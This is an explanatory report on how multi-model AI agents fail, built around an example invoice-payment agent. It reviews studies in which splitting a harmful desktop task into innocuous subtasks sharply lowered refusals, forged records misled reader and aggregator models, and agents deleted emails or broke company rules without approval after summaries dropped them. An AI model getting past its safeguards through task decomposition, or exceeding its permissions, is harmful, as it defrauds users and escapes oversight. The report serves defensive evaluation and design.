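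Meeting the conditions takes a lot of work. The integrator has to run trusted services that issue tasks, approve values from outside documents and confirm changes such as a name becoming an account number. It also has to find every route to a payment, including browsers and scripts, and put the same check on each. Computing time is the smallest part of the burden, with a median of about 7 milliseconds per action, excluding model and network time.

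These services can still be wrong. If a model approves an account number because it appears on a forged invoice, the fraudster gets paid and the payment is recorded as authorised. The fraud fails if staff approve the number only after phoning the supplier.

With CONTINUITY, none of 2,560 simulated attacks caused harm, compared with 65.6% under the best partial set of controls. But Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, generated the attacks from 32 kinds of fault that CONTINUITY was built to catch, and the tests used no language model. The result is evidence that the code follows the design, but it doesn't indicate how often real attacks would succeed.

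### Harm in multi-agent frameworks

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, measured what happens when real models share a task. They wrote 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Every instruction was harmless, and the danger appeared only as the agent carried it out. For example, an agent might have to log in to a website that turns out to be a phishing page, or forward a document that contains passwords. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something harmful in at least one of three runs.

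Some models worked alone, while others worked in frameworks where an orchestrator divides the task into subtasks and an operator carries them out on the screen. The table gives some of the attack success rates, most of them calculated from the published averages.

| Framework | Orchestrator | Operator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.0% |
| None | None | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% |
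| None | None | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (small open-weight model) | 95.0% |
| CoAct-1 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.7% |
| CoAct-1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.7% |
| CoAct-1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 83.3% |
| Agent-S2 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.3% |

Sonnet did much worse in a framework than alone, but mixing providers explains little of the difference. CoAct-1 was almost as unsafe with Sonnet in both roles as with GPT-5 directing Sonnet. The small open-weight model even did better with Sonnet directing it than alone. This is also not a composition failure in the strict sense, since a model that causes harm in 73% of tasks would not have passed a sensible test.

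Part of the increase may come from CoAct-1 having more steps in which to finish something harmful. It allowed up to five subtasks of five steps each, while Claude models working alone could take 15 steps.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that dividing the task is itself dangerous. Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when used alone but had carried out as part of CoAct-1. When they gave Sonnet the original instructions again, the attack success rate was 27.9%. When they gave it the orchestrator's subtasks as one list, the rate was 79.1%. Both tests used Sonnet alone, so the wording caused the difference. The researchers had picked tasks that showed the effect, so it would be smaller on average.

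The orchestrator also refused less often when it had to split tasks into smaller subtasks. GPT-5 refused 15 of 80 tasks when it handed over the whole task, and 5 when it had to divide the work into pieces of at most two steps. A step like "type the username" looks harmless, even when it is part of a task like "log in to the bank and transfer the money" that might prompt a refusal.

### Why question benchmarks found almost no effect

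In Gringras's scaffold experiment, adding a critic barely changed the average safety score. The critic received the complete question and answer, so the second call lost no information. In the desktop tasks, the operator received fragments, and the danger was on the screen. Gringras's results are closer to those of the desktop study for the scaffold that split questions into parts, which reduced safety.

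The two studies also count failures differently. Gringras scored single answers, while Ding and colleagues counted a task as harmful if any of its three runs was harmful. If every run had the same independent chance of harm, Sonnet's 73.0% would correspond to about 35% per run, and the 92.7% for GPT-5 with Sonnet to about 58%. The counting rule raises both rates but does not explain the gap between them.

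A benchmark of complete questions is a reasonable guide to an agent whose models all receive the complete task. The invoice agent's planner receives only a record, so the benchmark is a poor guide to that agent.

### A weaker model gets the risky step

Companies often give reading to a cheaper model because reading uses the most tokens. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this arrangement with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agents answered 180 questions about invented facts by searching a folder of records, some of them forged. The folder always contained the genuine record too, and a careful reader could detect the forgeries. In one condition a strong model read the files itself, and in the others it had to rely on a second model's report. The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed the forgery.

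| Agent and type of forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads and answers | Strong model relies on weaker reader | Strong model relies on equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, single note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Handing the reading to a second model did almost no harm when that model was equally strong. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that safety depends mainly on the pattern of interaction. These results count against that view, because the number of errors went from 0 to 75 while the pattern stayed the same.

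The title of Wang and Mannby's paper also oversimplifies the findings. With several forged documents, the strong model prevented nearly half of the errors its reader would have made alone. Some forgeries misled the strong models without a weaker model contributing to the error. In Codex, one type did so in 172 of 180 cases.

The researchers also combined models from different providers in a simpler agent they built themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the forgery in 98 of 180 cases when GPT-4o-mini did the reading, and GPT-5.5 followed it in 92 when the reader was GPT-5-nano. When the same strong model filled both roles, this happened in 1 to 6 cases. The reader's ability seems to matter much more than whether the models come from different providers, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects because no pair combined equally strong models from different providers.

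An integrator could have predicted most of these errors by testing the reader on forgeries, but the reader's contract in the invoice agent does not require that test. A model is therefore acceptable only if its test covers the risks of its role.

A provider's filter can also send the risky step to a weaker model, as with the invoice agent's fallback. The weaker model may then have to continue work that another model began. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which switching models partway through a task changed performance by 4 to 13 percentage points, sometimes for the better. The integrator can instead choose the model according to the risk. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes sending possible attacks to more robust models and ordinary requests to whichever model handles them best.

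### One model trusts another's output

A model may treat another model's output as if it came from the user or a reliable source. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it. Those models are now old, but newer ones still rely too heavily on what other agents report.

Wang and Mannby had a worker model read a source and write a report for an aggregator model, which gave the final answer without seeing the source. They tried five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When an attacker had misled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators also received the source, none of their 780 answers was wrong. They could recognise the error, but without the source they had nothing to check the report against.

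How a report reaches a model also affects whether the model accepts it. Models accepted the same false report in 85% of cases when it arrived as a tool result, and in 46% when it arrived as a message from another agent. In the invoice agent, the planner receives the reader's record as data, so it may rely on the record too much.

A check at the end of a chain of models can come too late to catch earlier errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains that write financial analyses. One model might invent a cost figure, and the next might use it to calculate a growth rate. A final check reduced the share of errors that survived by only a little, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because by then the text no longer contained the information needed to detect them. The invoice agent's reviewer should therefore see the original page as well as the record.

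### Warnings lost at the hand-off

A model that reads documents for another model may detect a problem without the other model learning of it. In Claude Code, the strong model mentioned the signs of forgery in all 180 cases when it read several forged documents itself. When a weaker model read them and reported to the strong model, its reports mentioned the signs in only 96 of 180 cases. The strong model then followed the forgery in 54 of the 84 cases without a warning and in 21 of the 96 with one.

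Missing warnings probably explain only part of the harm. Even with a warning, the strong model went wrong in 22% of cases, compared with fewer than 1% when it read the files itself. With the single forged note, reports without a warning did not lead to significantly more errors than reports with one.

Simple precautions reduced the agent's errors in a test with 40 cases per condition. The agent made 15 errors without precautions, 3 when the reader had to quote the original record, and 1 when the instructions included a note that the files might be unreliable.

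An agent can also pass on a warning without making clear that the next agent must stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notes that an approval is missing, the hand-off describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

Restrictions on information can disappear in the same way. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes hand-offs that keep a private fact but drop the rule about who may see it. The next model then discloses the fact without misjudging anything, because it never received the rule. The paper recommends giving such rules their own fields, as names and dates have. Similarly, a notes field in the reader's record would preserve the news about a change of bank.

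### Summaries that drop a rule

When a conversation grows too long, the scaffold often has a model replace the older part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive this summarization. Each test session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continued with unrelated work, and ended with a request that broke the rule.

None of the seven models broke a rule that was still visible, but after a summary they broke rules in 30% of sessions. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary omitted it, although this comparison also includes sessions in which someone tried to interfere with the summary. Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety rules that models often follow without being told.

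This is a composition failure in the strict sense. The acting model follows every rule in its context, and the summary lets the work continue, but the combined agent breaks a rule that is missing from that context.

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows how often the acting model broke a company rule, with 15 sessions for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
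|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

An integrator that tested GLM with summaries it wrote itself would see violations in 7% of sessions. The rate would rise to 53% if either of the other models wrote the summaries. Mixing models can also reduce violations. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when GLM wrote the summaries. The exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only 15 sessions, but the differences between the rows are large.

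*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found a similar problem with an agent that was cleaning up an inbox and needed approval before deleting anything. After a summary, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions (30%). In 28 of them, the summary had omitted the approval requirement.

Evidence from coding sessions is weaker. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents broke 7 of 24 rules that the summaries dropped (29%) and 26 of 137 that they preserved (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. Another 24 dropped rules never became relevant again. Chen's sessions, by contrast, always ended with a request to break the rule, and the summaries were very short. When Chen varied the length limit on summaries, violations rose from 7% at 300 words to 28% at 15 words.

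A simple remedy is for the scaffold to put the rule back after every summary, which reduced violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Rules in the system prompt did not decay either, because the scaffold did not summarise that part. If the finance department tells the invoice agent to hold all payments to one supplier, the scaffold should store that instruction outside the conversation.

### Conflicting rules from two providers

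Two providers may have different rules for the same request. Provider A's model might process an invoice for "exploit development" that provider C's model refuses to review. The scaffold then has to decide whether the refusal means the payment is wrong. If it treats the refusal as a technical fault and tries other reviewers until one answers, it in effect chooses the most permissive provider.

None of these experiments measured how often such conflicts occur or how agents resolve them. The integrator can at least decide in advance to block any payment that isn't clearly approved and send it to a person. This would delay some genuine invoices, especially from security firms.

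### Testing the hand-offs in the invoice agent

Tests of the whole agent can reveal these failures, but tests of each hand-off make it easier to find the cause:

| Hand-off | Test |
|---|---|
| Reader to planner | Put a note about a change of bank on 100 invoices and count the records that mention it |
| Planner to fallback | Switch models just after the supplier lookup and check whether the fallback still acts on a mismatch |
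| Planner to reviewer | Attach a warning to correct-looking payments and count how many the reviewer approves anyway |
| Long session to summary | Give an instruction to hold one supplier's payments, force a summary, then submit an invoice from that supplier |
| Reviewer to scaffold | Return a refusal, an empty reply and an unclear verdict, and check that the payment stops each time |

When a warning has a fixed meaning, code can pass it on more reliably than a model. If the lookup finds a different account, the scaffold can place a hold on the payment that only a person can remove. The hold then stays in place even if the planner describes the mismatch as a formality or a summary leaves it out.

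## Whether models from different providers fail independently

The invoice agent's reader comes from provider B and its reviewer from provider C. An integrator might choose a second provider on purpose, as Microsoft does when a Claude model reviews a GPT model's draft. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. Two companies made the models separately.
2. So the errors of one model are unrelated to the errors of the other.
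3. Each model is rarely wrong.
4. So both are very rarely wrong about the same invoice.

The step from 1 to 2 is weak because separate companies can make models with the same weaknesses, and some invoices are hard for any model.

### What independence means

Two models fail independently if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. For the reader and the reviewer, this means:

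P(reviewer approves a wrong payment | the reader caused the error) = P(reviewer approves a wrong payment | something else caused it)

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the first probability by the second. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio of 4 means that the reviewer misses the reader's errors four times as often as other errors. The ratio describes one pair of models on one set of inputs, so a reviewer may be independent of one reader but not of another.

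Coming from different providers is weak evidence that two models fail independently. Companies train on much of the same public text, and one company may build on another's open-weight model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published link between the two models.

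Models can also fail together without having anything in common. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for one shared reason, such as a power cut that stops two pumps. For the invoice agent, the shared reason could be a poor scan. Suppose that on any single invoice the two models do fail independently, but that both do worse on poor scans:

| Invoices | Share of invoices | Reader errs on | Reviewer misses an error |
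|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 9,000 | 6.25% of the time |
| Poor scans | 10% | 9 in 1,000 | 43.75% of the time |
| All | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% of the time, averaged over invoices |

If the integrator planted errors evenly across all invoices, it would measure a miss rate of 10%. But nine in ten of the reader's own errors are on poor scans, so the reviewer misses 40% of those errors. Let b be the chance that the reader errs on an invoice, and t the chance that the reviewer would miss an error on it. The average of their product is then:

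E[b·t] = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

0.0004 = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.0003

The covariance is positive when invoices that are hard for the reader tend to be hard for the reviewer too. In this example, the covariance accounts for three-quarters of the wrong payments.

### Evidence from separately written programs

Software engineers tested the same argument decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run at the same time, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, adding more of them would quickly make a wrong majority very unlikely.

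In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating, then ran the versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five coding agents and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest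 circle that contains them.

The same model wrote some of these programs in different languages, which could explain part of the overlap. But of the 158 pairs from different coding agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. The worst groups failed 419 times.

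*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among programs written by different models gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Twelve models, most of them small or old, wrote programs for 224 problems. Groups of three programs from different models achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figures were 27% and 24%.

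### How often language models share errors

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

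The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model errs when the first one does. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and have 10 of those in common, as expected if their errors are independent. If they give the same wrong answer to 6 of the 10, they agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, but the second model errs on only 10% of the questions that the first gets wrong. Agreement on wrong answers would matter if the scaffold had two models read each invoice and compared the account numbers, because the comparison would miss a double error only when both models returned the same wrong number.

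Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide something closer to what an integrator needs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases with known labels. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate e and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that one errs when the other has erred is:

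e + ρ(1 − e)

With e = 8% and ρ = 0.56, this is about 60%. Under independence it would be 8%.

Wrong labels may explain part of this, because every judge that correctly disagrees with a wrong label is counted as mistaken. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they reported this for much less accurate judges, whose own errors would hide the effect.

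Several studies compare models from the same family or provider with models from different ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for products in online shops, a task fairly close to reading invoices. The table shows the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study | Task | Same family or provider | Different ones |
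|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Changing the provider helped noticeably on product labels but little or not at all on the other tasks. All the correlations were well above zero.

Adding more models does not remove the errors they all share. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 7. Some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, but correlations between pairs also don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Three models could each be wrong on half of all questions, with each pair failing independently, and all three could be wrong together on a quarter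 of the questions or on none. An integrator with three or more models therefore has to count joint failures directly.

Forecasting produced even higher correlations, but they are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had since been decided. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors can correlate strongly even if the models share no mistaken belief. For example, two forecasters who guessed at random between 45% and 55% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The study shows that averaging these models' forecasts would not have helped much, but it doesn't show that the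 models reason alike.

### Choosing a reviewer that fails differently

A model may be more lenient when it reviews the work of a similar model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models accepted wrong solutions more often when the model they were checking produced solutions similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained most from a reviewer in another model family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine judge models tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

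*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in medicine, judges strongly favoured answers from their own model family, ranking them an average of 1.27 places closer to first than other judges did. This average includes each model's rankings of its own answers, so it cannot separate a preference for the family from a preference for itself. The invoice reader's record has only a few fixed fields and little recognisable style, so the bias is more likely to matter if the reviewer also sees an explanation from the planner.

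Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure that would predict shared failure. Such a measure could let an integrator find a dissimilar reviewer without testing every pair of models. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. Two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. The researchers then checked whether models whose answers had fewer patterns in common also gave fewer identical wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

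They did, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after the researchers controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared failures. The result could help an integrator shortlist reviewers, but it is far too imprecise for estimating a miss rate for invoices.

### How the baseline changes the result

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that many such measurements compare models with the wrong baseline. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will fail together more often than their average error rates predict, even if neither has influenced the other and their training had nothing in common. The researchers reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that allows for this:

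P(model j answers question i correctly) = σ(a_i·θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, a_i is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and σ converts the sum into a probability. On the first leaderboard, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On the second, models from the same families and developers still clustered together.

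The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed uncorrelated because any question they all missed was counted as hard. The correlation appeared when other companies' models were included, because some of those questions were not hard for every model. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

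Hossain and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this objection. When they adjusted for difficulty, which they measured with five open-weight judges, the average correlation among six commercial models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But weak judges may not reveal which cases are hard for strong models.

For the invoice agent, how often the models fail together matters more than why. In the poor-scan example, the difficulty of the scans explains all of the dependence between the models' errors, and the company still sends four times as many wrong payments as the product of their error rates predicts. The cause matters when the integrator chooses a remedy. A reviewer with different training may help with errors that come from shared training, but an illegible scan needs to be replaced with a better one.

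The criticism about the choice of questions applies fully to an integrator, because a correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for processing invoices. On some tasks, models' errors overlap little. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders and found that their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Even this low overlap need not mean that the models fail independently. If overlap is the share of a pair's errors that both models made, two independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

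### What a correlated check still adds

A reviewer that misses 40% of the reader's errors still stops the other 60%. The reviewer catches fewer errors when the two models tend to fail on the same cases, but as long as it can only block payments, it cannot raise the rate of wrong payments above what it would be with no reviewer.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total. In the main comparison, a fresh session of the same Claude model found 56 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of the 94 that Claude missed, so the two models did not fail independently. GPT-5.4 still found 29 errors that Claude missed.

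The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% on nearly the same material, so much of the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a different provider. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, and in other runs the mixed pair found as little as 45%.

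Each further check of the same kind catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models each error as having its own chance α of getting past a check, so the share of errors that survive k checks is the average of α^k. The errors that survive the first check are mostly those with a high α, and they are likely to survive the next one too. In Han's example, a check misses 30% of errors on average and the correlation between two checks is 0.3. Five checks then miss about 4.9% of errors, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. If 5% of errors can get past every check of this kind, adding more checks cannot bring the share missed below 5%. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

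Votes lose value in a similar way. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their average correlation was 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best judge matched or beat a panel of nine on all three datasets. An integrator should therefore compare a panel with its best member before paying for the rest.

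### The invoice calculation revised

The earlier argument for the invoice agent multiplied the reader's error limit of 1 in 1,000 by a 10% miss rate that the integrator had measured on planted errors. If the reviewer misses 40% of the reader's real errors, the limit on wrong payments rises from 1 to 4 in 10,000:

1/1,000 × 40% = 4/10,000

With 50,000 invoices a year, that allows 20 wrong payments instead of 5. To get back to 1 wrong payment in 10,000 invoices by improving the reader alone, the integrator would have to show that the reader errs on fewer than 1 in 4,000 invoices. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes 14,754 test invoices without an error, instead of 3,688.

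The integrator can measure how often the reviewer approves the reader's own errors as follows:

1. Run the reader on stored invoices with known correct accounts, and save every wrong record.
2. Pass each wrong record through the rest of the agent, with the payment tool disconnected, so that the reviewer receives exactly what it would receive in use.
3. Count the errors that would have led to a wrong payment, and the share of them that the reviewer approves.
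4. Plant errors of the same kinds on other invoices, measure the reviewer's miss rate on those, and calculate Ghanem's ratio for each kind of error.
5. Have the reviewer check each of the reader's errors a second time. If it approves mostly the same ones again, further reviews by the same model will add little.

A reader that makes errors on 1 in 1,000 invoices would make about 30 errors in 30,000. If the reviewer blocks all 30, the integrator can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 9.5% of errors like these. If the reviewer approves three of them, that upper limit is about 24%. Repeated reviews of one error do not count as separate errors.

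A very good reader might make only three errors in 30,000 invoices, too few for the integrator to learn much about the reviewer. But the integrator could then be 95% confident that the reader errs on fewer than 2.6 in 10,000 invoices, so the reviewer would have far fewer errors to catch.

The end-to-end replay of 30,000 invoices already reflects any dependence between the models' failures. The integrator can later reuse the saved errors to test a new reviewer within minutes, but a new reader requires a new set of errors.

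### When code is the better second line

If the reviewer misses 40% of the reader's errors, the integrator could add another check, which would have to stop three-quarters of those missed errors to bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000. In Song's experiment, the second model found 31% of the errors that the first had missed. A check written in ordinary code is more promising if a trusted record already contains the right answer. Ghanem points out that such checks lack the blind spots that models acquire in training, but detect only the kinds of error that someone wrote them to detect.

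| Error | A second model | A check without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reader misreads a digit | May misread the same smudge | Check digits catch most cases, and the supplier file catches the rest |
| Reader copies another company's account number from the page | May pick the same number | The supplier file shows a different account |
| Reader confuses two suppliers with similar names | Can compare addresses and the goods described | Works if the invoice has a valid order number |
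| Invoice contains a forged account number | Sees the same forged page | The supplier file shows a different account |
| Supplier file contains a false account | Will probably agree with the file | Code will agree too, so someone has to phone the supplier |

A second model is most useful in the third row, where the answer depends on context that no rule covers well. The two checks work best together if code handles everything it can and the integrator measures the second model only on the rest.

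A person is not automatically independent either. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its mistakes, and recommends that people record their own judgment before they see it. An employee who approves a supplier's change of bank should therefore check with the supplier before seeing the reviewer's verdict on the invoice.

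## What providers disclose and who answers for the gaps

An integrator has to test for many things that another company already knows. In the invoice example, provider A knows when it changes its filter, and the hosting company knows what precision it runs the reader at. The table compares what the agent's builder needs to know with what it can usually get.

| What the integrator needs to know | Who knows it | What the integrator can usually get |
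|---|---|---|
| Precision, chat template and hidden prompt of the hosted reader | Hosting company | A stated precision, which it can check only roughly |
| What triggers provider A's filter | Provider A | A general list of topics, and the name of the model that answered |
| Changes to filters, prompts and routing | Each provider and host | Announcements of some changes |
| What happens to the invoice data | Each provider and host | Written terms, which it mostly cannot verify |
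| Each model's error rate on these invoices | Nobody, until someone tests it | Scores on other tasks, plus its own tests |

Someone already knows every item in the table except the error rate. Better disclosure would not supply that rate, because no provider has tested its model on this company's invoices.

### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what companies had published about 30 general-purpose agents by the end of 2025. The sample has 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. To be included, an agent had to be able to do most of a task by itself. It also had to be widely searched for, or come from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety and evaluation.

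Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty because no information was found. Office platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents, often without any safety scores.

Only four agents in the index had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a system and what it found. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All come from companies that train their own models, so the index has no example for integrators that build on bought models to follow.

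Someone may have run the tests even where an entry in the index is empty. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents, and large customers may receive more under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index is therefore good evidence of what a buyer could find out before signing a contract, at least at the end of 2025.

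Knowledge about an agent can be split among the companies involved, as it is with HubSpot's Breeze. Businesses build their own agents on Breeze by filling in templates, and Breeze automatically selects an OpenAI model. HubSpot mentions a security test by an outside firm but publishes neither the method nor the results. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will build, and those customers have no way to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that when several companies contribute to an agent in this way, no single one is clearly responsible.

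Because almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, an outage or a drop in safety at one provider could affect many of them at once. Staufer and colleagues point out that this concentration could also make evaluation easier, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. For example, a good public test of how often each model calls the wrong tool would help thousands of integrators choose a planner. They would still need their own tests, because the same model can behave very differently in different scaffolds, as Gringras found.

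### Why nobody sees the whole chain

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), use "cascade" for the way effects build up as components pass data to one another. In their example, a company runs a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee who has had a stressful day writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The chatbot retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about the employee.

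Every component may have worked as designed. The outside service's provider does not know that the service's answer will lead to a report, and the company does not know how the provider defines a crisis. Neumann and Singh argue that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, so nobody can observe the combined effect. An audit of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, while an audit of the finished chatbot might reveal too many reports but not which component to change. Publishing the model's weights would help only a little, because the software around the model could remain hidden.

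The paper offers this invented example and a review of how people audit language models, but it doesn't measure how often cascades do harm. It also probably understates what an integrator can see. In the invoice agent, every hand-off passes through the scaffold, so the integrator can log what it sends to each model and what comes back. Gringras found the missing answer options by tracing questions this way. The integrator can't see inside a provider's service, where hidden prompts, filters and routing act on a request before any reply comes back.

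Providers have some good reasons for secrecy. Neumann and Singh note that attackers could use published safety prompts to design ways around them. But a provider can tell its customers when a filter changes without explaining how it works.

### What EU law makes providers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. These companies probably include those that build agents for their own use, because the Act defines a system provider to include anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. Annex XII sets out the minimum content of the documentation. The table covers each item, combining two overlapping items on formats.

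| Annex XII item | Use for the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Whether the provider expects the model to handle payments | What counts as an error |
| Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider allows automated payments | Which filters enforce the policies |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Which release this is and where to get it | Later changes under the same name |
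| Interaction with other hardware and software | How tool calls work | How often the calls are right |
| Versions of relevant software | Whether a chat template is out of date | What an outside host actually runs |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Rough size, for comparing hosting costs | Precision in use |
| Types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether the model reads scans, and when a long session needs a summary | Accuracy on poor scans |
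| Licence | Whether the company may use the model commercially | The host's own terms |
| Instructions, infrastructure and tools for integration | How to build the scaffold | Fallback routing |
| Data used for training, testing and validation | Whether the reader and reviewer learned from similar sources | The results of the tests |

No item on the list covers test results, so a provider can describe the data it tested on without revealing how often its model called the wrong tool or followed a planted instruction. The list also omits notice of changes, retirement dates and the storage of customers' data.

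An integrator could argue that the law requires more than the list, which is only a minimum. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the documentation has to help integrators understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and the limitations are hard to understand without error rates. However, the Commission's summary of the required content includes only the same kinds of items as the annex, so a provider that leaves out test results has a reasonable defence.

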